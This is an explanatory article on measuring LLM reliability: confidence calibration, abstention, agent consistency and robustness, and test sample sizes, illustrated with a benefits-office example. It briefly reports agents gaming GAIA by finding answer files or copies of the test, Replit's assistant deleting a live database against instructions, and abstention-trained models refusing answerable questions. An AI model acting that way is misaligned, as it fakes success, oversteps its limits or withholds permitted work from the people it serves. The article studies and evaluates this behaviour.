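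## Confidence and abstention

A model that gets 20 of the benefits office's 100 questions wrong can still be useful if the clerk knows which answers to doubt. Suppose the office's software marks 30 answers as uncertain, and 18 of the 20 wrong ones are among them. The clerk looks up those 30 in the regulations and passes on the other 70, two of which are wrong. To catch 18 errors without the marks, she would have to look up about 90 answers. A mark can mean the model declined to answer, which is called abstention, or that its confidence score fell below a cut-off.

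### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score can come from the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities, but this depends on wording as well as content. If a model is certain that a claimant keeps her payment but is equally likely to write "She keeps it" or "Her payment continues", each version gets at most half the probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, which arises when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written that the answer must be C, it gives C a very high probability as the next token, however weak the reasoning was.

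The clerk can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes one request and works with commercial services that don't disclose token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced the source of this number by altering activations, the intermediate values a model computes. The model assessed its answer while writing it, stored the assessment just after the answer, and retrieved it when asked for its confidence. The assessment contained information that the token probabilities lacked.

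Agreement among repeated samples is a third source of confidence scores. The office's software could ask a question ten times, group the answers by meaning and use the share in the largest group as the score. This costs ten times as much as asking once, and it fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

The fourth is a trained probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the answer is right. It requires access to the model's internals and a large set of answers that someone has checked.

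A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly by another, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators should specify which measure they used for every test.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all answers:

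ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

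The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better. Here are three imaginary models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the first 50 questions (49 right) | 80% | 98% | 99% |
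| Confidence on the other 50 (31 right) | 80% | 62% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.145 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.167 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the clerk choose which 20 answers to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can get an ECE of zero this way, by always giving a confidence equal to its accuracy. Model C is overconfident but separates right answers from wrong ones as well as Model B does. If the office had records of past results, it could read Model C's "90%" as 62%, but no such correction would help with Model A.

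The Brier score nevertheless ranks Model C last. A standard decomposition shows why:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for all three models. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. It is 0 for Model A and 0.032 for the other two. Model C's calibration error of 0.039 more than cancels that advantage, so its score is 0.167.

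### Answering only above a threshold

If each answer has a confidence score, the office can set a threshold, use the model's answers that score above it and send the remaining questions to staff. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate, but the model then answers a smaller share of the questions. Suppose the office checks 1,000 answers from a well-calibrated model that is right 80% of the time.

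| Stated confidence | Questions | Wrong | Answered with the threshold here | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 300 | 1% |
| 96% | 150 | 6 | 450 | 2% |
| 90% | 150 | 15 | 600 | 4% |
| 76% | 200 | 48 | 800 | 9% |
| 36% | 200 | 128 | 1,000 | 20% |

If the office tolerates errors in at most 2% of the answers it gives out, the model can answer 450 questions and staff have to handle the other 550. This limit stops 191 of the model's 200 errors, but staff must also answer 359 questions that the model would have answered correctly. A limit of 4% would let the model answer another 150 questions.

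The 2% error rate is an average, and answers at the 96% level are wrong twice as often. If the office wanted every answer to be at least 98% likely to be right, as under Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule, it could use only the top 300.

Models tend to state only a few different percentages, which limits the choice of threshold. When *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) plots error against the share of questions answered, the curve for stated confidence is a series of steps. If the model in the table stated 96% for all of the top three groups, it would still be perfectly calibrated. But the strictest threshold would let through 600 answers with 4% wrong, so the office could not meet its 2% limit.

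### What models state and how often they are right

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

That 9-point gap depends on how hard the questions are. Models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, but underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. On the logic puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o was slightly more confident than its o3 model (86% versus 82%) but much less accurate (36% versus 97%).

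Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Given a person's sex and minimum age, a model predicts the age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true probability comes from American life tables. On average, models gave 34% for the 1-year range, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it was 92%.

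Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. Some may have memorised the life tables, since about 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses showed strong signs of it. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost none and still had an ECE of 0.040, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole difference. Unfortunately, when cleaning the data, the researchers excluded 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", even though a clerk would want to see those hedges.

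*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. These covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A volunteer with internet access answered the same questions, with one minute for each. The fourth column, calculated from the published accuracy, shows the Brier score each would have got by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

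| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tie for the top score among the models. More of Gemini Pro's score comes from accuracy, while Claude's confidence is more informative. Claude's stated confidence improves its score by 0.079 over a constant confidence, compared with 0.040 for Gemini Pro. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative, though one person is a weak baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 55% confidence every time.

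ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with random guessing at a stated 25%, which scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 did worse. That comparison is harsh on Claude Opus 4.1, which was right two-thirds of the time and whose confidence carried some information. An office would obviously prefer it to a guesser that admits to guessing.

### Which score works best

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of confidence score on eight open models with 7 to 47 billion parameters, and found trained probes the most reliable. Four of the scores came from the sources above, and the fifth was the probability a model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a statement was true. The scores had to separate true statements from false ones, or questions the model would answer correctly from those it wouldn't. Stated confidence and agreement among samples were workable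 alternatives only for models with instruction training.

Later work on small models mostly supports the case for probes. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was nearly useless. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) finds that trained estimators can substantially outperform even the best methods based on stated confidence if developers guard against overfitting, and suggests that overfitting explains why other comparisons disagreed.

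*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three of the sources on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen models. After adjustment, stated confidence had the lowest ECE (0.037, against 0.050 for the probe and 0.070 for agreement among ten samples), but agreement had the best Brier score and twice the resolution of stated confidence. Stated confidence looked well calibrated largely because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, much like Model A. The probe was at a disadvantage because it was trained to predict whether samples would disagree rather than whether the answer was right. For factual questions, a simple classifier that counted the words in the question often matched the probe's early layers, so a probe may partly be detecting the topic.

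The biggest change since 2024 is that the leading commercial models now state useful confidence percentages, as the *ConfidenceBench* results show. This matters to the benefits office because the office can't train a probe on a model whose internals the supplier keeps secret.

### How wording changes confidence

Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so a model should have answered whenever it was more than 67% sure. The three measures barely agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. The models rated their confidence at 90 or higher in 87% of cases, but they passed on more than a quarter of those questions in the third version.

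Rewording the question can also change the score. Mahaut and colleagues found that a model's confidence in a fact often changed when the fact was paraphrased or translated. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found that most of the ten methods they tested were robust, but they varied only the instructions and compared cases where the answer kept the same meaning. Mahaut and colleagues varied the statement or question itself, which is closer to what claimants do.

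Xia and colleagues also found the opposite fault, that most methods gave similar confidence to answers that meant different things. They illustrate this with a simulated score that depends only on how hard the question is, yet achieves an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would help the clerk find difficult questions, but if the model tells one claimant that she keeps her payment and another in the same position that she loses it, both answers might get 80% confidence.

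### Whether reasoning training harms abstention

Some questions have no answer that a model could give with confidence. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for example, an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions, including ones with missing details, false premises or outdated facts. Abstention includes saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

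None of the 20 models did well on all the tests, and larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answers. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

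Two pairs of models are a small sample, but later studies had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, all with at most 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining relative to answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Further training that penalised reasoning past that point raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, with little loss in answering ability.

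The most recent test is closer to the benefits office case, because the models could use documents. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave 27 models a March 2025 copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft and asked them 1,000 questions about the game. Of these, 300 concerned features that the wiki documented only later, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. A good response to that question is that the documents don't cover it. Qwen3 32B instead replied that copper horse armour didn't exist and would therefore give 0 points.

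Without the wiki, turning on reasoning lowered correct abstention in eight of 13 models and raised it in none. Many of the lost abstentions became denials like Qwen's. With the wiki, the effect varied from model to model. The effect of reasoning also changes if denials count as abstentions. The strict scoring, which doesn't count them, suits the office better because a clerk who asks about an exemption introduced last week needs to hear that the model's documents don't mention it. Answering "there is no such exemption" could cost a claimant money.

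Supplying documents raised correct abstention much more than reasoning lowered it. The average rose from 17.1% without the wiki to 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Letting the models search up to two more times lowered the average to 46.4% and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than a percentage point.

Reasoning models state better percentages yet abstain less, but the two results come from different tasks. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability every time, whereas an abstention test measures whether a model expresses doubt unprompted. In *ConfidenceBench*, the stronger models' stated confidence fell to about 25% on unknowable questions when the prompt asked for a number. The office may therefore do better to request a percentage and set its own threshold than to rely on the model to abstain.

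The harm probably comes from what developers reward rather than from reasoning itself. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. Rewarding only right answers left its ECE on mathematics at 0.32, compared with 0.34 before, and raised it from 0.47 to 0.52 on other subjects. They also tried a reward based on the Brier score:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward that penalizes the squared error of its stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.36 for stating 95%, so the model does best by stating the true chance. This reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 elsewhere. The model at first stated almost only high percentages, so it couldn't learn when low ones would earn a better reward. When it was taught to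 use the whole range before training with the reward, ECE fell to 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere.

### The cost of refusing too often

A model that declined every question would have perfect recall on an abstention test, and training a model to abstain can move it partway towards declining everything. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain handled unanswerable questions at least as well as much larger models. Thakur and colleagues tested that model and two others with similar training. All three abstained more often when they should, but they also declined more questions that they could have answered. In effect, the training had made them more cautious without making them better at telling which questions they could answer.

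Trust-Align 3B is the clearest case. Its training raised correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. If the benefits office received 1,000 questions, 50 of which its documents couldn't answer, a model with those rates would correctly decline about 45 of the 50, or 27 more than before the training. It would also decline 536 of the other 950, which staff would have to answer themselves.

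## Why a model passes some tests and fails others

Trust-Align 3B abstains very well but answers too rarely. Lopsided results like this are common, which is easiest to see by running many tests on the same models. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models as agents, so a single task could take many steps.

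### The experiment

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and people typically get over 90% of them right. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an airline's agent for something, such as changing or canceling a booking. The agent succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the expected state. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

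Each agent attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and then repeated the tasks under altered conditions. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways to imitate hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In another, each tool call had a 20% chance of an injected fault, such as a timeout. A third test changed the format of the data, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund larger than the fare.

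Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task agree:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. Suppose the benefits office has an agent work out one claimant's entitlement five times, and the agent succeeds four times. Then p is 0.8, 2p − 1 is 0.6, and the task scores 0.6², or 0.36. The task would score 0.04 with three successes, and 1 with either five successes or five failures.

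According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, an earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed at all. The old scores are therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. In an older edition of Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, they work out to between 8 and 20 of the 26 tasks, depending on the model. The corrected formula is statistically better, but the clerk might find the old number easier to use.

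Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the reworded instructions with accuracy on the originals:

R = min(accuracy on rewordings / accuracy on originals, 1)

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90. Fault robustness is the same ratio with faults in place of rewordings.

### What improved and what did not

The table shows three of the 15 models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench figures come from the project's pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from March 2024, and GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026. Calibration is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so higher is better in every row.

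| | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
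| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Share without a rule violation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2, but its outcome consistency was almost the same. Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and rule compliance had improved noticeably, while outcome consistency had improved little. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it solves from those it doesn't, generally rose on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. GPT-5.5, for example, had slightly worse discrimination than GPT-5.2, even though its confidence was closer to its accuracy.

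Claude 3 Haiku's discrimination of 0.41 on τ-bench may be misleadingly low. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts a pair of tasks with equal confidence as zero instead of a half, so a model that gave every task the same percentage would score 0 rather than 0.5, the score for chance. A score below 0.5 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was more confident when it failed.

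Agents also varied in how they reached a result. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on GAIA for using the same types of action from run to run, but only 0.53 for taking them in the same order. Its score for consistent resource use was 0.61, which means its costs and running times typically varied by about half their average. An office could tolerate varying costs more easily than varying decisions, but it would have trouble budgeting, and an auditor would have to check a different sequence of steps for each run.

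Rule violations became rarer, but not necessarily mild. Rabanser and colleagues weight severity at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of τ-bench cases. Princeton gives it a harm score of 0.40, which is 1 minus the average severity of those violations, so the average was 0.60, above medium. This seems at odds with the paper's description of most violations as low to moderate. The most common violation across models was a wrong charge or refund, which is also what a benefits office would worry about most.

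In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models.

### Were faults really easier than rewordings?

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents handled technical failures better than changes in phrasing, which they call counterintuitive. Averaged over both benchmarks, 12 of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 on fault robustness, but only two did on prompt robustness.

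Part of the explanation is that the fault test was mild. The appendix describes the agent as retrying failed calls, but in the pseudocode the testing software retries them, up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the code works as printed, the agent saw only about 2% of tool calls fail. A rewording, by contrast, changed the instruction for the whole task.

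The rewordings don't always preserve a task's difficulty. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample rewording mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Faghih and colleagues put their paraphrases through three filters and a human check, while Rabanser and colleagues describe only removing formatting and discarding anything under ten characters. Some rewordings may therefore have made tasks easier and others may have dropped necessary details, so a score of 0.91 could be too high or too low.

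Even with a fairer test, the two scores probably would not match. On τ-bench, a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid actions, but on GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and base every later step on what it finds. For several models, rewording reduced accuracy slightly on τ-bench and much more on GAIA.

### Why small models look consistent

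Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. But when Faghih and colleagues reworded questions, larger Qwen models were generally more stable. Nalbandyan and colleagues had also found that the largest Llama model repeated its own answers far more often than the smallest.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more robust to rewording. Their contrary result concerns repeated runs of an identical task, and it depends heavily on how they scored those runs.

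Outcome consistency records only whether the agent succeeded, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers gets a perfect score. A weak model that fails most tasks can therefore easily get a high score. Nalbandyan and colleagues compared the answers themselves and would have counted those five as disagreements.

The τ-bench results show this. The paper specifies five runs for each of the 26 tasks, but the dashboard's figures fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% success rate matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (three runs per task), and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs per task) gives that percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree and 0.11 if they don't. GPT-5.5's runs must therefore have agreed on 21 tasks, GPT-5.2's on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku's on 19. The scores are similar, but at least 18 of GPT-5.5's 21 unanimous results were successes, and at least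 16 of Haiku's 19 were failures.

An agent's accuracy also sets a minimum for its outcome consistency. If its average accuracy is a, the minimum is (2a − 1)², the score it would get if every task had the same success rate. For Claude 3 Haiku on GAIA, with an accuracy of 12.9%, the minimum is 0.55. For GPT-5.5, at 62.8%, it is 0.07. Much of Haiku's lead on GAIA (0.84 against 0.60) therefore follows from how rarely it succeeded. On τ-bench, the two models' accuracies, 20.5% and 79.5%, are equally far from 50%, so both have a minimum of 0.35. The comparison is fairer there, and the larger model, GPT-5.5, scores slightly higher.

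Outcome consistency is not quite independent of accuracy, though Rabanser and colleagues say that their measures are. Using few runs also inflates every model's score, because runs sometimes agree by chance. A task with a 50% success rate should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

Model size may still have a real effect. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs diverge more. A small model that has only one way to search for a document will use it every time. This explanation is plausible for long tasks with many possible paths, but it would not apply to a question with a one-word answer. A test of it should compare models of different sizes at similar accuracy.

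### Averages, training and trade-offs

The ratio used for prompt robustness can hide errors that cancel out. In the earlier example of the office, where rewording changed the verdict for 16 claimants in 100, prompt robustness would be a perfect 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues measure agreement task by task for repeated runs but not for rewordings. So a model can do well on their prompt test and badly on the one by Faghih and colleagues, even with the same questions.

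Developers' training choices probably explain some of the uneven progress. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies have deliberately worked on calibration and rule compliance, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the idea, because their model's calibration improved substantially only when the reward depended on it. We have little reason to expect consistency across runs to improve as quickly if training doesn't reward it.

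Improving a model on some criteria can also make it worse on others. A developer who trains a model to answer more readily, or an office that tells it to be careful, makes much the same trade-off as an office that moves its confidence threshold. This is how Claude Fable 5.1 can score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on accuracy but do worse on hallucinations, and why GPT-5 mini invented less but also recalled less after a single added instruction.

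This trade-off depends on how well a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With better discrimination, the same office could answer more questions and make fewer errors. The lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA is more worrying than the other flat results, because discrimination determines how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones.

Consistency can also conflict with finding a good solution. An agent that follows the same steps every time is easy to audit, but it may get stuck when a website is down and another route would have worked. Rabanser and colleagues add that training for consistency could discourage models from exploring, which is how they discover new strategies. They note that some agents may need a temperature above zero to reach their best accuracy. Their own tests, mostly at zero, may therefore overstate how consistent such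 agents would be in use.

### Faulty answer keys

Sometimes a model fails a test because the test is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 τ-bench tasks. Some had answer keys with the wrong passenger details, and some required the agent to break the airline's policy by cancelling flights. Others were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

Errors in the answer key lower some scores but don't affect others. Suppose the benefits office writes its test from last year's regulations, so the key is wrong for 20 of 100 questions. A model that knows the current rules answers 95 correctly, including those 20, and states 95% confidence throughout. It scores only 75 under this key, so it appears overconfident by 20 points. Its outcome consistency is unaffected, because it is marked wrong on the same 20 questions every time.

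Rabanser and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the full set of tasks with the 26 checked ones. On the checked tasks, accuracy rose, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness did not reliably change. In an older edition of the dashboard, GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting has a calibration score of 0.68 on the full set and 0.81 on the checked tasks. Removing the bad tasks therefore reduced its apparent calibration error by about 40%, from 0.32 to 0.19.

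Faults in the testing software can be just as misleading. While preparing the final results, the Princeton team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a file stored beside the questions, and that some went straight to websites hosting a copy of the test. An agent that looks up the answer appears accurate and may appear consistent too. The software also lacked a component for reading Excel spreadsheets, so agents failed every task that involved one. Failing every time would have raised their outcome consistency on those tasks to 1. The team has since fixed both problems.

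### Composite scores

A buyer who has to compare a dozen measures will want a single number. Rabanser and colleagues provide one:

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of scores for outcomes, action sequences and resource use. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. Robustness is the average of the ratios for faults, data formats and rewordings.

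The overall reliability score is a poor guide to which model to use. On GAIA, one model scores 0.82 but gets only 25.7% of the tasks right, while GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 and gets 62.8% right. Outcome consistency, which is whether the agent reaches the same result each time, counts for only a ninth of the score, though it matters most to two claimants in identical circumstances. If a model went from perfect outcome consistency to none, its score would fall by 0.11.

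The composite also makes progress look slower than it is. Across both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% and an overall reliability of 0.69, while the top-ranked model has 74.6% and 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues draw their main conclusion, that reliability lags behind accuracy, from this kind of contrast. But Haiku's reliability started so high partly because its robustness score, which makes up a third of the composite, was already 0.92 and had almost no room to grow. The gains are closer when measured by the distance from a perfect score, since the failure rate fell by 70% and the reliability shortfall by 58%. The outcome consistency of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA is better evidence for the conclusion than the composite is.

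Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the 0.18-point gap between those two models. Most of the change is in how well newer agents estimate their own success, but a reader who sees only the overall figure could easily mistake it for more consistent behavior.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the composite score because an agent that behaves well except for causing a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. Replit's coding assistant, for example, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. The researchers argue that tests of harm severity could have exposed this kind of weakness before release. That is a reasonable hope, but they made the argument in hindsight and did not test the Replit product.

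*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that the ranking of agents also depends on the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge. An agent may rank higher just because it suits the chosen tasks. For systems that take actions or keep a memory, the survey adds two properties: recoverability (recovering after something goes wrong) and governability (keeping the system under control). Neither is part of the Princeton composite. An office whose agent updates claimants' records would care a great deal about being able to undo a mistaken update.

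### Whether better models make the problem go away

One could object that all these measures matter only temporarily, because a model that is always right is also consistent, robust and, if it always states full confidence, perfectly calibrated. On this view, developers should work on capability, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept in their appendix that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, just as a perfectly accurate classifier would be equally accurate for every group of people. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two equally accurate models can still fail in very different ways.

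The reply underestimates the objection in one respect, because accuracy doesn't have to be perfect to guarantee high consistency. By the formula above, an agent with 90% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy at least 0.96. High accuracy similarly limits how many answers can change when someone rewords a question. The point about harder benchmarks isn't convincing either, since a benefits office's questions don't get harder when researchers write a new test. On a narrow and stable task, better models may well solve most of the consistency problem. The office would face the problem again if it gave those models harder work, such as deciding disputed claims.

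A highly accurate model can still fail tests of discrimination (whether it is more confident when it is right) and severity (how harmful its errors are). A model that is right 99% of the time could state the same confidence for every answer, and its few errors could be the most harmful ones. If an office used that model to answer 100,000 questions a year, 1,000 answers would be wrong, and a clerk couldn't tell from the stated confidence which ones to check.

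## Pass marks and how much testing they need

Whether the benefits office should accept a model that is wrong 1% of the time depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose each answer saves €4 of staff time, and each wrong answer that reaches a claimant costs €400 on average in lost payments and appeals. Using the model without checking its answers then saves money only if it is wrong less than 1% of the time, because 4/400 = 0.01. This pass mark applies only to this task and this mix of questions. If the same model could stop payments by itself, its errors would cost more and the pass mark would have to be stricter.

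The pass mark can be lower if a clerk checks each answer. Suppose checking costs €2 of the clerk's time and catches nine errors in ten. The saving falls to €2, but an error by the model now costs only €40 on average, so the office breaks even at an error rate of 2/40, or 5%. The same reasoning explains why Rabanser and colleagues want a stricter standard for agents that act without review, and why reviewers want high recall when they screen research papers.

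### What a clean test supports

An office that needs a failure rate below 1% can't establish it with 100 questions, even if the model gets them all right. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time would therefore pass 100 tests 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the office needs the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

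(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Independent tests, all clean | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.00% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |
| about 3 billion | one in a billion |

The last row, from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), shows why nobody could confirm by sampling alone that a system meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures. The paper proposes proving most of a program correct and sampling only the rest. The benefits office could do something similar. If ordinary, verified software answered 90% of questions by looking up payment rates, a 1% failure rate on the remaining 10% would mean failures on 0.1% of all questions.

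The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being good enough. If the office tested three models that each failed 1% of the time, there would be a 14% chance that at least one passed.

With one failure in 299 cases, the office could no longer claim a failure rate below 1%, only one below 1.6%, according to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026). A test that allows one failure needs 473 cases to support the 1% claim. The extra cases may be worth running, because good models often fail the test that allows none. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would pass the 299-case test only 74% of the time. It would pass the longer test 92% of the time.

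How much evidence is enough also depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad model than to delay a good one. Kaur (2026) turns this into a rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a mistaken approval is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the office initially considers a bad model and a good one equally likely. To justify approval, the test result must then be at least 100 times as probable for a good model as for a bad one. If a bad model fails 1% of the time and a good one 0.5%, n tests without a failure are (0.995/0.99)ⁿ times as probable for the good model, so the office needs 915 such tests. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, it needs 9,204.

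### Why five paraphrases are not five tests

All these numbers assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the office writes 60 questions in five wordings each and gets 300 correct answers. If the model's answers depend on whether it knows the rule, it will usually get all five wordings of a question right or all five wrong. If it always does, the office has in effect run only 60 tests and can claim a failure rate below 4.9%, not 1%.

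Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

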